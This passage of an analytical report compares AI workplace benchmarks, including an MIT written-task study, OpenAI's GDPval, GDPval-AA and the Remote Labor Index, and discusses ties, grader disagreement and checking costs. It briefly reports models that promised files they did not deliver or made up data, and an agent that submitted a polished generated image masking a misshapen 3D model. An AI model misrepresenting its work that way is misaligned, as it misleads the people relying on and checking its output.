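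Mertens and colleagues found a tide. Suppose AI succeeds at 60% of tasks of some length. In their data, it would succeed at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. When they applied the same analysis to METR's original data, the decline was four times as steep, which would take success from 60% to about 34%. Newer models were also better than older ones by about the same amount at every length. (Larger models released at the same time as smaller ones were better mainly at short tasks.)

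If the horizon doubles every 131 days, METR's figures for Mythos imply that AI's success rate on a task of fixed length rises from 20% to 80% in about 20 months. At the pace of the MIT study, the same rise takes almost seven years. The slower pace would give workers and governments more warning, as Mertens and colleagues emphasise, but moving to longer written tasks wouldn't protect workers for long.

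An employer might stop checking AI's work only once it succeeds 99% of the time. Neither group has measured when AI will reach that rate, but extending their curves gives rough dates.

| 99% success on | METR's software tasks | MIT's written tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Six-minute tasks | Mid-2026 | 2033 |
| Eight-hour tasks | Late 2028 | 2035 |

The dates in the METR column are probably too early, because they depend on a part of the curve that fits badly: models sometimes fail very easy tasks. Even so, the table shows that with a rising tide, AI could spend years producing work that is usually good enough but that somebody still has to check, then become reliable at short and long tasks within a year or two of each other. By this strict standard, coverage would stay low for a long time and then rise quickly across most written work, which the tide metaphor obscures. With a crashing wave, coverage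 would begin sooner and spread more steadily from short tasks to long ones.

A flat curve also makes time horizons a poor measure of progress, because when success barely depends on task length, a small improvement at every length lengthens the horizon a lot. In the MIT data, the length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, much faster than in METR's trend, but the leading models' 80% horizon never got past about five minutes during the study. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

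### Why the curves differ

METR's focus on software does not seem to explain the different shapes, because the decline in the MIT study's computer and mathematical occupations was almost as gentle as in the study as a whole. Mertens and colleagues also ruled out METR's very short tasks as the main cause, since removing them hardly changed the slope of METR's curve. Errors in workers' estimates of how long tasks take could flatten the MIT curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

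They suspect that the nature of the tasks matters more. METR's tasks tend to have one correct result, and a single mistake can ruin hours of work, while a plan for a staff training day can still be usable if it contains a weak paragraph.

The way the MIT researchers wrote the assignments probably contributed too. Each had to fit in about 150 words and contain everything the model needed, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. Some assignments would supposedly take a person a week. If most of that week goes on finding documents, talking to colleagues and trying things that don't work, the assignment already includes much of what that work would produce, and the model has to write about as much as it would for a one-hour task. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should, if anything, make AI look worse at long tasks, and 84% of the answers were under 600 words.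 These points address the limit on answers but not the information supplied in the assignment.

Inconsistent ratings would also flatten the curve. Suppose workers misjudge one in five good answers and one in five bad ones. If the true success rate falls from 90% on short tasks to 50% on long ones, the measured rate falls only from 74% to 50%. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that judging only the final output can introduce noise, but doubt that it affects their estimates much. Only one worker rated each answer, so the size of the effect is hard to check.

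### What 88% to 97% would cover

The projected 88–97% applies to text that a model can produce from a complete set of instructions, which is only part of most jobs. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any group of occupations, at 69%, and legal work had the lowest, at 49.8%. The study tested only the written parts of repair jobs, not the repairs themselves, so these rates don't mean that AI is better at repairing boilers than at drafting contracts.

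The workers also judged the answers without an employer's context. A manager might know that a customer has already complained twice, or that last year's budget used different categories. AI systems would need the same information, and Mertens and colleagues note that providing it can be difficult, expensive or restricted by law. The study excluded tasks that involve opening files, using software or going back and forth with a client. Today's agents can do some of those things, so excluding them doesn't always make AI look more capable than it is.

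A score of 7 is easier to give in a survey than at work, where the person who accepts a document may be held responsible for it. The workers didn't have to act on the advice or check whether a calculation was right. They also rated only AI's answers, so we don't know how often they would have given a colleague's work a 7. An AI score of 88% would be better than human if people's work passed 85% of the time, but worse if it passed 99% of the time.

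Even if the projection of 93% is correct, AI would not necessarily cover 93% of these tasks. One answer in 14 would be unusable, and someone would have to check every answer to find the unusable ones, as with the bookkeeper's invoices. Checking a tax calculation might take nearly as long as doing it.

### Will progress continue at the same rate?

Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because the computing power used to train leading models has grown by several orders of magnitude, and they expect further growth to become very expensive. Improvements in chips and training methods may also slow. If the odds of success had improved at half the measured rate since mid-2024, the success rate on the typical task would reach about 80% by 2030 instead of 93%. At twice the measured rate, it would reach 99%.

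Progress also appears to be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that in October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. Halving the doubling time would halve every wait in the extrapolation formula. But METR's finding applies to tasks that are easy to measure, where its horizons already seem to overstate AI's abilities.

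Calling the MIT projection an "upper bound" therefore seems too strong, although a slowdown is quite possible. The newest model in the study came out in August 2025, and the researchers are still collecting ratings, so they could test the projection long before 2030 by adding newer models. The median task takes a person 2.75 hours. If the trend has held, a leading model released at the end of 2026 should produce a minimally sufficient answer to that task about 80% of the time.

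## GDPval: AI work compared with professionals' work in 44 occupations

Unlike the MIT study, OpenAI's GDPval test compares AI's work directly with people's. Graders see two pieces of work made for the same request, one by an AI system and one by an experienced professional, and say which is better without knowing who made which.

In September 2025 the best model's work won or tied in 47.6% of these comparisons, and by April 2026 the figure was 84.9%. This rate measures how often a model's work was judged at least as good as a professional's, and it can overestimate or underestimate the share of office work that AI can do.

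### How OpenAI built the test

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector, it includes the mostly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. The 44 occupations include software developers and audio and video technicians, and together they pay about $3 trillion a year.

GDPval counts an occupation as "mostly digital" if digital tasks make up at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks, weighted by how important, frequent and relevant they are. GPT-4o labelled each task as digital or not. Up to 40% of a qualifying job can therefore be non-digital work that GDPval doesn't test.

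The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years' experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of those who applied. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans among these products. About five reviewers checked each task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, but the 2025 scores come from a public "gold" subset of 220, or five per occupation.

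The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, by the experts' own estimates. A few very long tasks raise the average. Half of the gold tasks take five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours.

Each model attempted every gold task three times, and three graders from the relevant occupation compared each attempt with the professional's version. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model, and each comparison took more than an hour. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from AI. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

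GDPval therefore compares AI with experienced professionals rather than median workers. The AI meets the quality bar if a peer prefers its work or can't choose between the two. A person has picked the task, written the instructions and gathered the files, but nobody helps the AI after that. Cost doesn't affect the score.

### One task: a stage plot for a touring band

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one of the public tasks in full. In that task, an audio technician for a touring band has to send each venue a stage plot, a one-page diagram of where the musicians stand and what equipment they need.

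The instructions are about 500 words long. The two main singers hear themselves through earpieces but also want wedges, which are floor loudspeakers that point at performers. The drummer sings too, has no earpiece, and wants a wedge at the ten o'clock position that plays both singers' voices. The guitarist wants a wedge that plays the guitar. The bass player needs a microphone for talking between songs, a wedge with a little extra bass, and two boxes for connecting an accordion and an acoustic guitar. The technician must draw and label all of this, list the inputs and outputs at the top, and export the page as a PDF.

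The task is easy to understand but has many details to get right. The requests require seven outputs, five for wedges and two for earpieces. The wedges must be numbered counterclockwise from stage right. Stage right is the performers' right, which is the left side of this page, so the bass player's wedge is number 1. The drummer's is number 5 if the drums are in their usual place at the back. Anyone who thought stage right meant the right side of the page would draw the whole band in mirror image. The instructions also seem to put the drum kit in the wrong place, "center down stage", since downstage is the front. An experienced technician would probably put it at the back anyway.

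A grader might have to choose between a plot in which every connection is correct but the icons overlap, and a better-looking one that leaves out the accordion. With no answer key, two competent graders could disagree. Across the gold tasks, pairs of graders agreed 71% of the time, compared with roughly 50% expected from random choices.

### The scores from September 2025 to April 2026

| Model | Score reported | Win-or-tie rate |
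|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

OpenAI called GPT-5.2 the first model to match or outperform human experts on well-specified tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. The April scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

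Some of the differences between models come from how the work looks. Claude Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5 in 2025 mainly because of its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling the model to look at its files before submitting them. This removed the squares, cut the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64%, and raised the win rate by five percentage points. The improvement was real, since a client would reject a report full of black squares, but the prompt added no knowledge of the occupations.

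By April the test had probably become too easy to separate the best models. GPT-5.5 Pro, which costs six times as much as GPT-5.5 and is meant for harder problems, scored 82.3%, slightly lower than the cheaper model. Since graders often disagree, even a model that always did better work than the professional would lose some comparisons.

The 84.9% appears to be the last win-or-tie rate OpenAI published for the original test. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported results from another company's version instead, and in September, the results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* did not include GDPval.

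In November OpenAI reported results from GDPval v2, a successor that uses longer and more complex work from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra while producing 22% less output, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than its predecessor. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) repeats these gains.

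A gain of 6.2 points shows that the model improved, but not how its work compares with a professional's. The score could have risen from 30% to 36.2%, or from 80% to 86.2%. The gain also can't be added to the 84.9%, because the tasks are different. GDPval v2 is internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't examine its tasks as they can the 220 public ones.

### GDPval-AA, which ranks models against each other

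The other company's version is GDPval-AA, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. It gives the 220 public tasks to many models, and AI judges compare one model's work with another's. The results become Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. If two models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of comparisons that model A wins is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

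so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

In June 2026 Artificial Analysis set its rating scale so that professionals' work scored about 1000, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2*. GPT-5.5 scored 1531. The rating formula implies that AI judges would prefer its work to a professional's about 95% of the time, whereas OpenAI's figure for the same model was 84.9% even with ties included. The formula may be unreliable across such a wide gap, but AI judges also seem to favour AI work more than human graders do. OpenAI had a similar problem with its own automated grader, built on GPT-5, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time overall and less often when it judged work by OpenAI's stronger models.

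In September Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the scale by fixing a DeepSeek model's rating at 1600, so people's work is no longer the ranking's reference point. In late November Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three are effectively level.

Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced, on GDPval-AA. A gap of that size means judges would choose the older model's work about 56% of the time. On the firm's own test of office work, Astra's analysis had improved but its presentation had got worse. If the same happened on GDPval-AA, the judges gave a lot of weight to presentation.

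### What score would two equal professionals get?

A win-or-tie rate of 50% sounds like equality, but it is equality only if there are no ties. Suppose two equally good professionals do the same tasks, and graders can't choose between their work in a share $t$ of comparisons. Each professional wins half of the rest, so each has a win-or-tie rate of

$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

With 20% ties, both score 60%. They can both be above 50% because each tie counts for both of them.

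The share of ties also changes what GPT-5.2's 70.9% means. The professional's work won the other 29.1% of comparisons, however many ties there were.

| Ties | Score of two equal professionals | GPT-5.2's work preferred | Professional's work preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 70.9% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 60% | 50.9% | 29.1% |
| 40% | 70% | 30.9% | 29.1% |

If there were few ties, graders clearly preferred GPT-5.2's work. If 40% of comparisons were ties, they preferred it about as often as they preferred the professionals' work. OpenAI's statement that the model performed at or above expert level is true in every row, so it doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

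The 2025 result looks less impressive when ties are separated from wins. Patwardhan and colleagues described the best models as approaching parity with experts, but Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied only 47.6% of its comparisons and lost 52.4%. If 20% were ties, it won 27.6%, so graders preferred the professional's work nearly twice as often. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9%, which puts it well past parity unless about 70% of its comparisons were ties, and that is hard to believe.

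### Why 70.9% is not coverage

The 70.9% is a share of comparisons, and very different situations could produce it. AI might do better work every time on 71% of the tasks and worse work every time on the others. An employer could then give the first group to AI and keep people on the rest. Or AI might do worse work 29% of the time on every task, and somebody would have to check all of it. The actual pattern is presumably somewhere in between.

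Comparing AI work with a professional's also doesn't show whether a task is covered, because work can meet an employer's standard and still lose to better work. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the comparisons GPT-5 lost and sort its failures by severity.

| Second expert's opinion of GPT-5's losing work | Share of losses |
|---|---|
| The AI's work was actually better | 23% |
| Acceptable, but the professional's was better | about 48% |
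| Bad, and not fit for use | about 26% |
| Catastrophic | about 3% |

"Catastrophic" means harmful or dangerously wrong, for example a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

These are percentages of the losses, which were 61.2% of GPT-5's comparisons. About 18% of all its work was therefore bad or catastrophic, and just under 2% was catastrophic. If all the work that won or tied was usable, GPT-5 produced something usable about 82% of the time, more than twice its win-or-tie rate of 38.8%.

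It is also too high because one serious failure in 55 is a lot for work that nobody checks. If GPT-5.5's losses had the same mix of severity, about 4% of its work would be unfit for use and one piece in 220 would be catastrophic. The second experts didn't rate the professionals' work this way, so it isn't clear how much better a person would do.

The gold subset also includes only 208 of the 1,470 relevant O\*NET tasks in these occupations, or 14%. Even if AI covered 70.9% of those 208, that would be only about 10% of the full list. Many untested tasks resemble the tested ones, so the real share is probably higher, but the test can't show how much higher. And as in radiology, a job can still need people even when AI does part of it well.

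### Which work AI did best

In 2025 the strongest models came close to matching professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* highlights Claude Opus 4.1's results in the same three sectors. In some other sectors, every model scored low. Scores also varied by occupation, with several models near parity in some occupations and every model scoring low in others.

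The figures for single occupations are not very reliable, since each depends on only five tasks. If a model went from always losing on one of those tasks to always winning, its score for the occupation would rise by 20 points. Someone who wants to know whether AI can do a particular job would learn more from reading the five tasks than from the percentage.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest on PDFs, spreadsheets, slides and every other type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 scored highest. Although these systems are trained mainly on text, scores for plain text were low overall. Different occupations produce different kinds of file, so the plain-text tasks may have been harder.

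AI did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and its scores fell steadily as tasks got longer. This agrees with the results from METR and the MIT study. Longer GDPval tasks involve more material and more chances to go wrong, but they still come with complete instructions, so they are probably easier than long stretches of ordinary work.

The models also lost for different reasons. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow all of the instructions. Gemini and Grok also often promised a file but didn't produce it, or ignored the data they were given. GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting. All of them sometimes made up data or miscalculated.

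### How much time AI saves if an expert checks the work

OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 did GDPval tasks more than 11 times as fast as experts, at less than 1% of the cost. Those figures cover only the model's own time and price. Patwardhan and colleagues had already worked out what happens when an expert checks each piece of work and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. The average time is

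$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ the time to check its work, $H$ the time the expert would take alone, and $w$ the model's chance of success, for which they used its GDPval score. On the gold tasks, $H$ averages 404 minutes and $R$ averages 109.

GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task, 90 times as fast as a person. But an expert then spent 109 minutes checking the work and, 61% of the time, another 404 minutes doing the task themselves. The total averaged 360 minutes per task, 11% less than without the AI. The cost fell from $361 to about $307, although the model's work cost less than a dollar. With GPT-4o, the expert would have been faster working without the AI.

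| Model and score | Average minutes per task | Compared with the expert alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 12.5% | 464 | 15% longer |
| GPT-5, 39.0% | 360 | 11% shorter |
| GPT-5.2, 70.9% | 264 | 35% shorter |
| GPT-5.5, 84.9% | 207 | 49% shorter |
| A model that always succeeds | 146 | 64% shorter |

The first two rows follow the 2025 calculation. The other three extend it, assuming that the model takes 37 minutes, one eleventh as long as the expert. As models improve, checking takes up the largest share of the time. Even a model that never failed would make the expert less than three times as fast if the expert still checked everything. Experts could save more time only if they could trust the work unchecked or check it much faster.

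The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that experts discard all work that would lose to a professional's version. Nearly half of GPT-5's losing work was acceptable, and an expert could repair much of the rest. Patwardhan and colleagues add that people would get better at instructing the model and faster at checking its work, and that the calculation leaves out the time normally spent checking a human professional's work.

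The savings estimate optimistically assumes that the expert catches every error, which seems unlikely given how often the graders disagree. GDPval acknowledges leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields could cancel out the savings from hundreds of successful tasks. The estimate also leaves out the time spent writing complete instructions, which an expert working alone may not need.

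### The main criticisms, and OpenAI's answers

The most important criticism is that the instructions already contain part of the work. A technician on a real tour would have to ask five musicians what they want to hear, follow up with the one who doesn't reply, and notice that the accordion needs its own connection. The request in the GDPval task includes all of this information. Graders rated 89% of the gold tasks as well specified.

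Patwardhan and colleagues accepted this criticism and tested how much it mattered. They cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, largely because it had trouble working out the context. The experiment tested only GPT-5, and newer models may handle vague requests better. The shorter instructions also left out only information that was still in the files or that a professional could infer, which is easier to recover than something only a colleague knows.

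The AI also gets one attempt and no feedback. Real clients ask for changes, and often discover what they want only when they see a draft. The lack of back-and-forth probably makes GDPval harder than real work in one way, because AI can revise a document in minutes and a second attempt might fix many of the failures. But it also makes the test easier, because the AI never has to negotiate with a difficult client or keep track of a request that changes over several weeks. OpenAI says it plans to add more interaction in later versions.

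Patwardhan and colleagues say they also left out physical work, communication between people, proprietary software, personal data and knowledge that professionals have but rarely write down. They call the test a limited first cut of knowledge work. An AI that could do only GDPval's tasks would therefore fall well short of OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, unless "most economically valuable work" means only work on self-contained documents and files. The Remote Labor Index, which uses whole freelance projects, and Epoch AI's test on its own staff's tasks are closer to ordinary work in some of these ways.

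OpenAI also has an interest in the results, since it sells the models it is testing. It chose the occupations, hired the professionals and decides which scores to publish. The original paper gives some reason to trust OpenAI, because a competitor's model came first and OpenAI described its own model's failures in detail. Its later choices are harder to judge. OpenAI left GDPval out of GPT-6 Astra's launch tables when Astra was doing worse than its predecessor on the public tasks, but it may have dropped the test because scores had become too high to distinguish between models.

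Publishing the 220 gold tasks lets outsiders inspect them, but it also lets any developer train a model on them or on similar ones. Part of the rise from 47.6% to 84.9% could reflect training on this kind of task. OpenAI has 1,100 more tasks that it hasn't published. If independent professionals graded several companies' newest models on those tasks and the scores were close to the public ones, it would be much clearer that the improvement extends beyond the test.

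## The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index mostly uses projects that freelancers had already finished for paying clients, such as an animated advertisement or a set of floor plans, whereas professionals wrote GDPval's tasks for the test. An AI system has to produce everything the client ordered. The index's main score is the automation rate, the share of projects in which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to about 16% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. GPT-5.5's automation rate was 6.3%, although its work won or tied in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons.

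### How the index works

The center, a research non-profit, built the index with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. The team recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site. The team collected 550 projects, mostly from these freelancers, and kept 240, in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

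The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects, including one that took 450 hours, raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633, or about $22 an hour. Together the projects were worth $143,991.

The AI gets the client's brief and files but can't ask questions or get help. Three judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. There is no partial credit, and cost doesn't affect the automation rate.

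This measure is closer to coverage than GDPval's win-or-tie rate, because the judges assessed whether a client would accept the work. But the comparison favours the human in two ways. The judges knew which version was the professional's, while GDPval's graders did not. The team also kept only projects that the professional had completed successfully, so the human score is automatically 100%. A second freelancer given the same brief would presumably fail sometimes, but Mazeika and colleagues didn't measure how often.

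The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, which sounds more reassuring than it is. If two judges each pass a share $p$ of the projects at random, they agree on a share

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

of them. With $p$ at 3%, slightly above the best early score, this comes to 94.2%, so judges could agree that often simply by failing nearly everything. The team's own checks are better evidence. They reviewed every piece of AI work that passed, and also examined 50 random comparisons without finding any AI work that the judges had wrongly rejected.

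### One project: a ring with a different stone

One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone (a long oval with pointed ends) instead of the original emerald-cut one (a rectangle with trimmed corners). The freelancer received a photograph and a table of specifications, and had to deliver a 3D model of the new ring with realistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

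The job is to change one part of a design and keep the rest. A marquise stone has a different outline, so the setting that holds it has to change too. The pictures must also show the same ring as the model.

When Scale AI launched the index in 2025, it described an agent that ignored the photograph and submitted two newly generated images. They looked amateurish and showed two different rings. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 delivered a 3D model and a much better ring, but the Center for AI Safety still judged it unprofessional because its prongs (the small claws that grip the stone) were rounded and low-effort. Jewellers often use V-shaped prongs to protect a marquise's fragile points, so a client might well have noticed the rounded ones.

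The automation rate counts both attempts as failures, although the later one was far closer to acceptable. To measure such progress, Mazeika and colleagues also had judges compare one AI's work with another's, and converted the results into Elo ratings on a scale that sets human professionals at 1000. The six agents in the original paper had ratings between 411 and 509.

### How the early agents failed

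Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems that judges had noted in about 400 evaluations. One piece of work could have several.

| Problem | Share of AI work affected |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Some of these failures were obvious. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and in another project a house looked different from one view to the next. Agents often couldn't check their own work, especially when this meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game.

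AI systems succeeded at some jobs that mainly involved producing sound, images, text or code, such as sound effects for a retro video game, two Halloween advertisements and an interactive chart.

### The scores up to July 2026

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists scores for 15 systems, including these six. The last column gives each percentage as a number of projects.

| System | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 |
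|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Scale Labs says it uses only 230 private projects for scoring, but the percentages fit a total of 240, so the ten projects that anyone can download seem to count too. Even if a developer had trained a model on all ten, this would add at most 4.2 percentage points to the model's score.

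Fable 5 has two published scores. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both reported 16.1%. According to The Decoder, the team could evaluate only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% corresponds to passing 35 of those 218. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6% (35 of 240). The Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8%, which corresponds to passing 38 of 240, so the team apparently evaluated the other 22 projects later, and Fable 5 passed three of them.

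The two scores differ by much less than the uncertainty in either. If we treat the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work, Fable 5's true rate could be from about 12% to 21%. No later score seems to be public, so it isn't clear how much better the models released since July, such as GPT-6 Astra, would do.

Weighting the projects by price can change the result a lot. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, because the projects it passed were cheaper than average.

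### Better models or better conditions?

Between October and July, the testers changed the time limit, spending limit and tools as well as the model. The original agents had an hour per project by default and a spending limit of $30, but used only $2.34 on average. In July each model had up to 24 hours, a graphics processor when it needed one, and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text.

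The July tests also added a second agent as a critic. It opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief, and the first agent revised the work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. This addresses the early agents' failure to check their own work. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic helped but gives no figure for how much.

Older models were scored under the older conditions, so it isn't possible to say exactly how much of the rise comes from better models and how much from better conditions. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both had the new set-up, and their scores differ by 7.5 points, more than half of the 13.3-point rise. Most of that difference is probably due to the better model, since Fable 5's larger budget mainly made up for its higher price. The other 5.8 points come from both better models and better conditions. Running Opus 4.6 again with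 the critic and the larger budget would show how much the conditions contributed.

Until then, extrapolating the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% would be a mistake. The odds of success grew by a factor of about seven in nine months, compared with a factor of about 1.5 per year in the MIT study of written tasks. Testers can raise the time limit from one hour to 24 hours only once, and raising it again to several days may help less.

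Larger budgets also weaken the economic case for using AI. If every project used Fable 5's full $150 budget and 15.8% passed, each success would cost about $950, while the average freelancer charged $633. The actual cost is lower because most projects finish before reaching the limit. But a client would also have to review about six pieces of work, on average, to find an acceptable one. The judges took about 11 minutes to review each piece, and they had a professional's version for comparison, which a client wouldn't have.

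### Why people still judge the work

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to do it. The agent opens the AI's work and the human freelancer's in the relevant software, inspects both and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted the agent's threshold until it passed about as much of four older models' work as human judges had, then tried it on two newer models.

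| Work judged | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The match in the first row doesn't show that the AI judge is accurate, because the team set the threshold to produce that match. On the newer models, the AI judge's rates were 2.9 and 2.3 times too high. An error of that size would have turned Fable 5's 15.8% into roughly 40%. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can still help developers tell whether one model is better than another.

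One project shows how a judge could be misled. The client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D model in design software and look around it to discover this. Current agents are bad at using such software, whether they are doing the work or judging it.

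Older models' faults were often obvious without that effort, which may be why a threshold that worked for them was too lenient for newer ones. Human judges, who have a guideline of 20 minutes per project, could eventually have the same problem and pass work with faults that a client would find a week later. Mazeika and colleagues expect judges to agree less as AI work improves, and suggest using more experienced judges and giving them more time.

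### Longer projects were not harder

METR's time horizons depend on AI failing more often at tasks that take people longer. But in the Remote Labor Index, success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. For example, current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art or coding work that would take a person hours.

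The index therefore can't produce a time horizon, and knowing that a project took a freelancer 20 hours doesn't help much in predicting whether AI can do it. Length may still matter within a single field, though. A long animation could be harder than a short one, even if animations in general are no harder than music transcriptions. There are too few successes to check this properly. Opus 4.8 passed only 20 projects, so dividing them into five groups by length would leave about four in each.

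### What the projects leave out

More than half of the categories in the Remote Labor Index involve design, video, audio, 3D modelling, architecture or games. The index also includes some data analysis, translation, market research and contract law, but no bookkeeping.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing, business writing and advertising copy because AI could already do many of those projects and including them would reveal little about further progress. The exclusion makes sense for tracking improvement, but it lowers the score. If writing made up a fifth of the index and Fable 5 passed 70% of the writing projects, the automation rate would be about 27%.

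Other exclusions probably raise the score. The index has no projects that depend on talking to clients, working in a team, or waiting months for results (as in search-engine marketing). The briefs also had to be complete, so the AI never had to notice that the client had left something out.

Mazeika and colleagues call the index a highly representative sample of remote knowledge work. They have good evidence that the projects are representative in length, because completion times were similar to those of 275 jobs by 60 randomly chosen Upwork freelancers. Their evidence is weaker for the kind of work. They had a language model sort the names of Upwork's categories into software, research and writing, and everything else. This counts every category once, however many jobs it contains, and they acknowledge that actual jobs lean more towards software. The automation rate is best understood as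 a score on difficult, mostly visual projects, not as the share of all remote work that AI can do.

The choice of projects probably also explains much of the gap between GPT-5.5's scores on GDPval and on the index. GDPval has a much larger share of software, research and writing than the index when both are sorted the same way. Project length is a less likely explanation, since longer projects in the index were no harder than shorter ones.

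### Demand for freelancers

Even if AI can finish only a small share of projects alone, demand for freelance work was shifting as people used AI more, according to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork. Clients were asking for new combinations of skills, and AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours of work.

Those budgets may be larger because clients are buying different things, not because AI makes an ordinary project bigger. An AI system that answers customers' emails, for example, would probably cost more than a logo.

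In early 2026, Upwork's managers told investors that AI was clearly reducing business in contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). The index's median project, at $200, is within that range. Huxiu also cites the data firm Vollna, which examined more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found that postings had fallen in 11 of 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation.

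These falls are compatible with an automation rate below 4% at the time. The index excludes most writing. Also, a shop owner who needs a poster may accept a worse one that costs almost nothing, or make it herself with AI's help. Either way, a freelancer can lose the job without AI having to meet a professional standard. The counts don't show how much of the fall AI caused, since clients may also have had less money or moved to other platforms.

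Freelance work in generative AI and creative production grew. Upwork (2026) reported 90% more new contracts for it than a year earlier, with earnings per contract down 13%, which implies that total earnings rose about 65%. Some of that money may have come from clients who would previously have hired an illustrator or a video editor. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit if people believe that AI creates work for freelancers. Upwork had no such reason to tell investors that AI was hurting its small contracts, so that evidence is more convincing.

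## Epoch AI's test of its own staff's tasks

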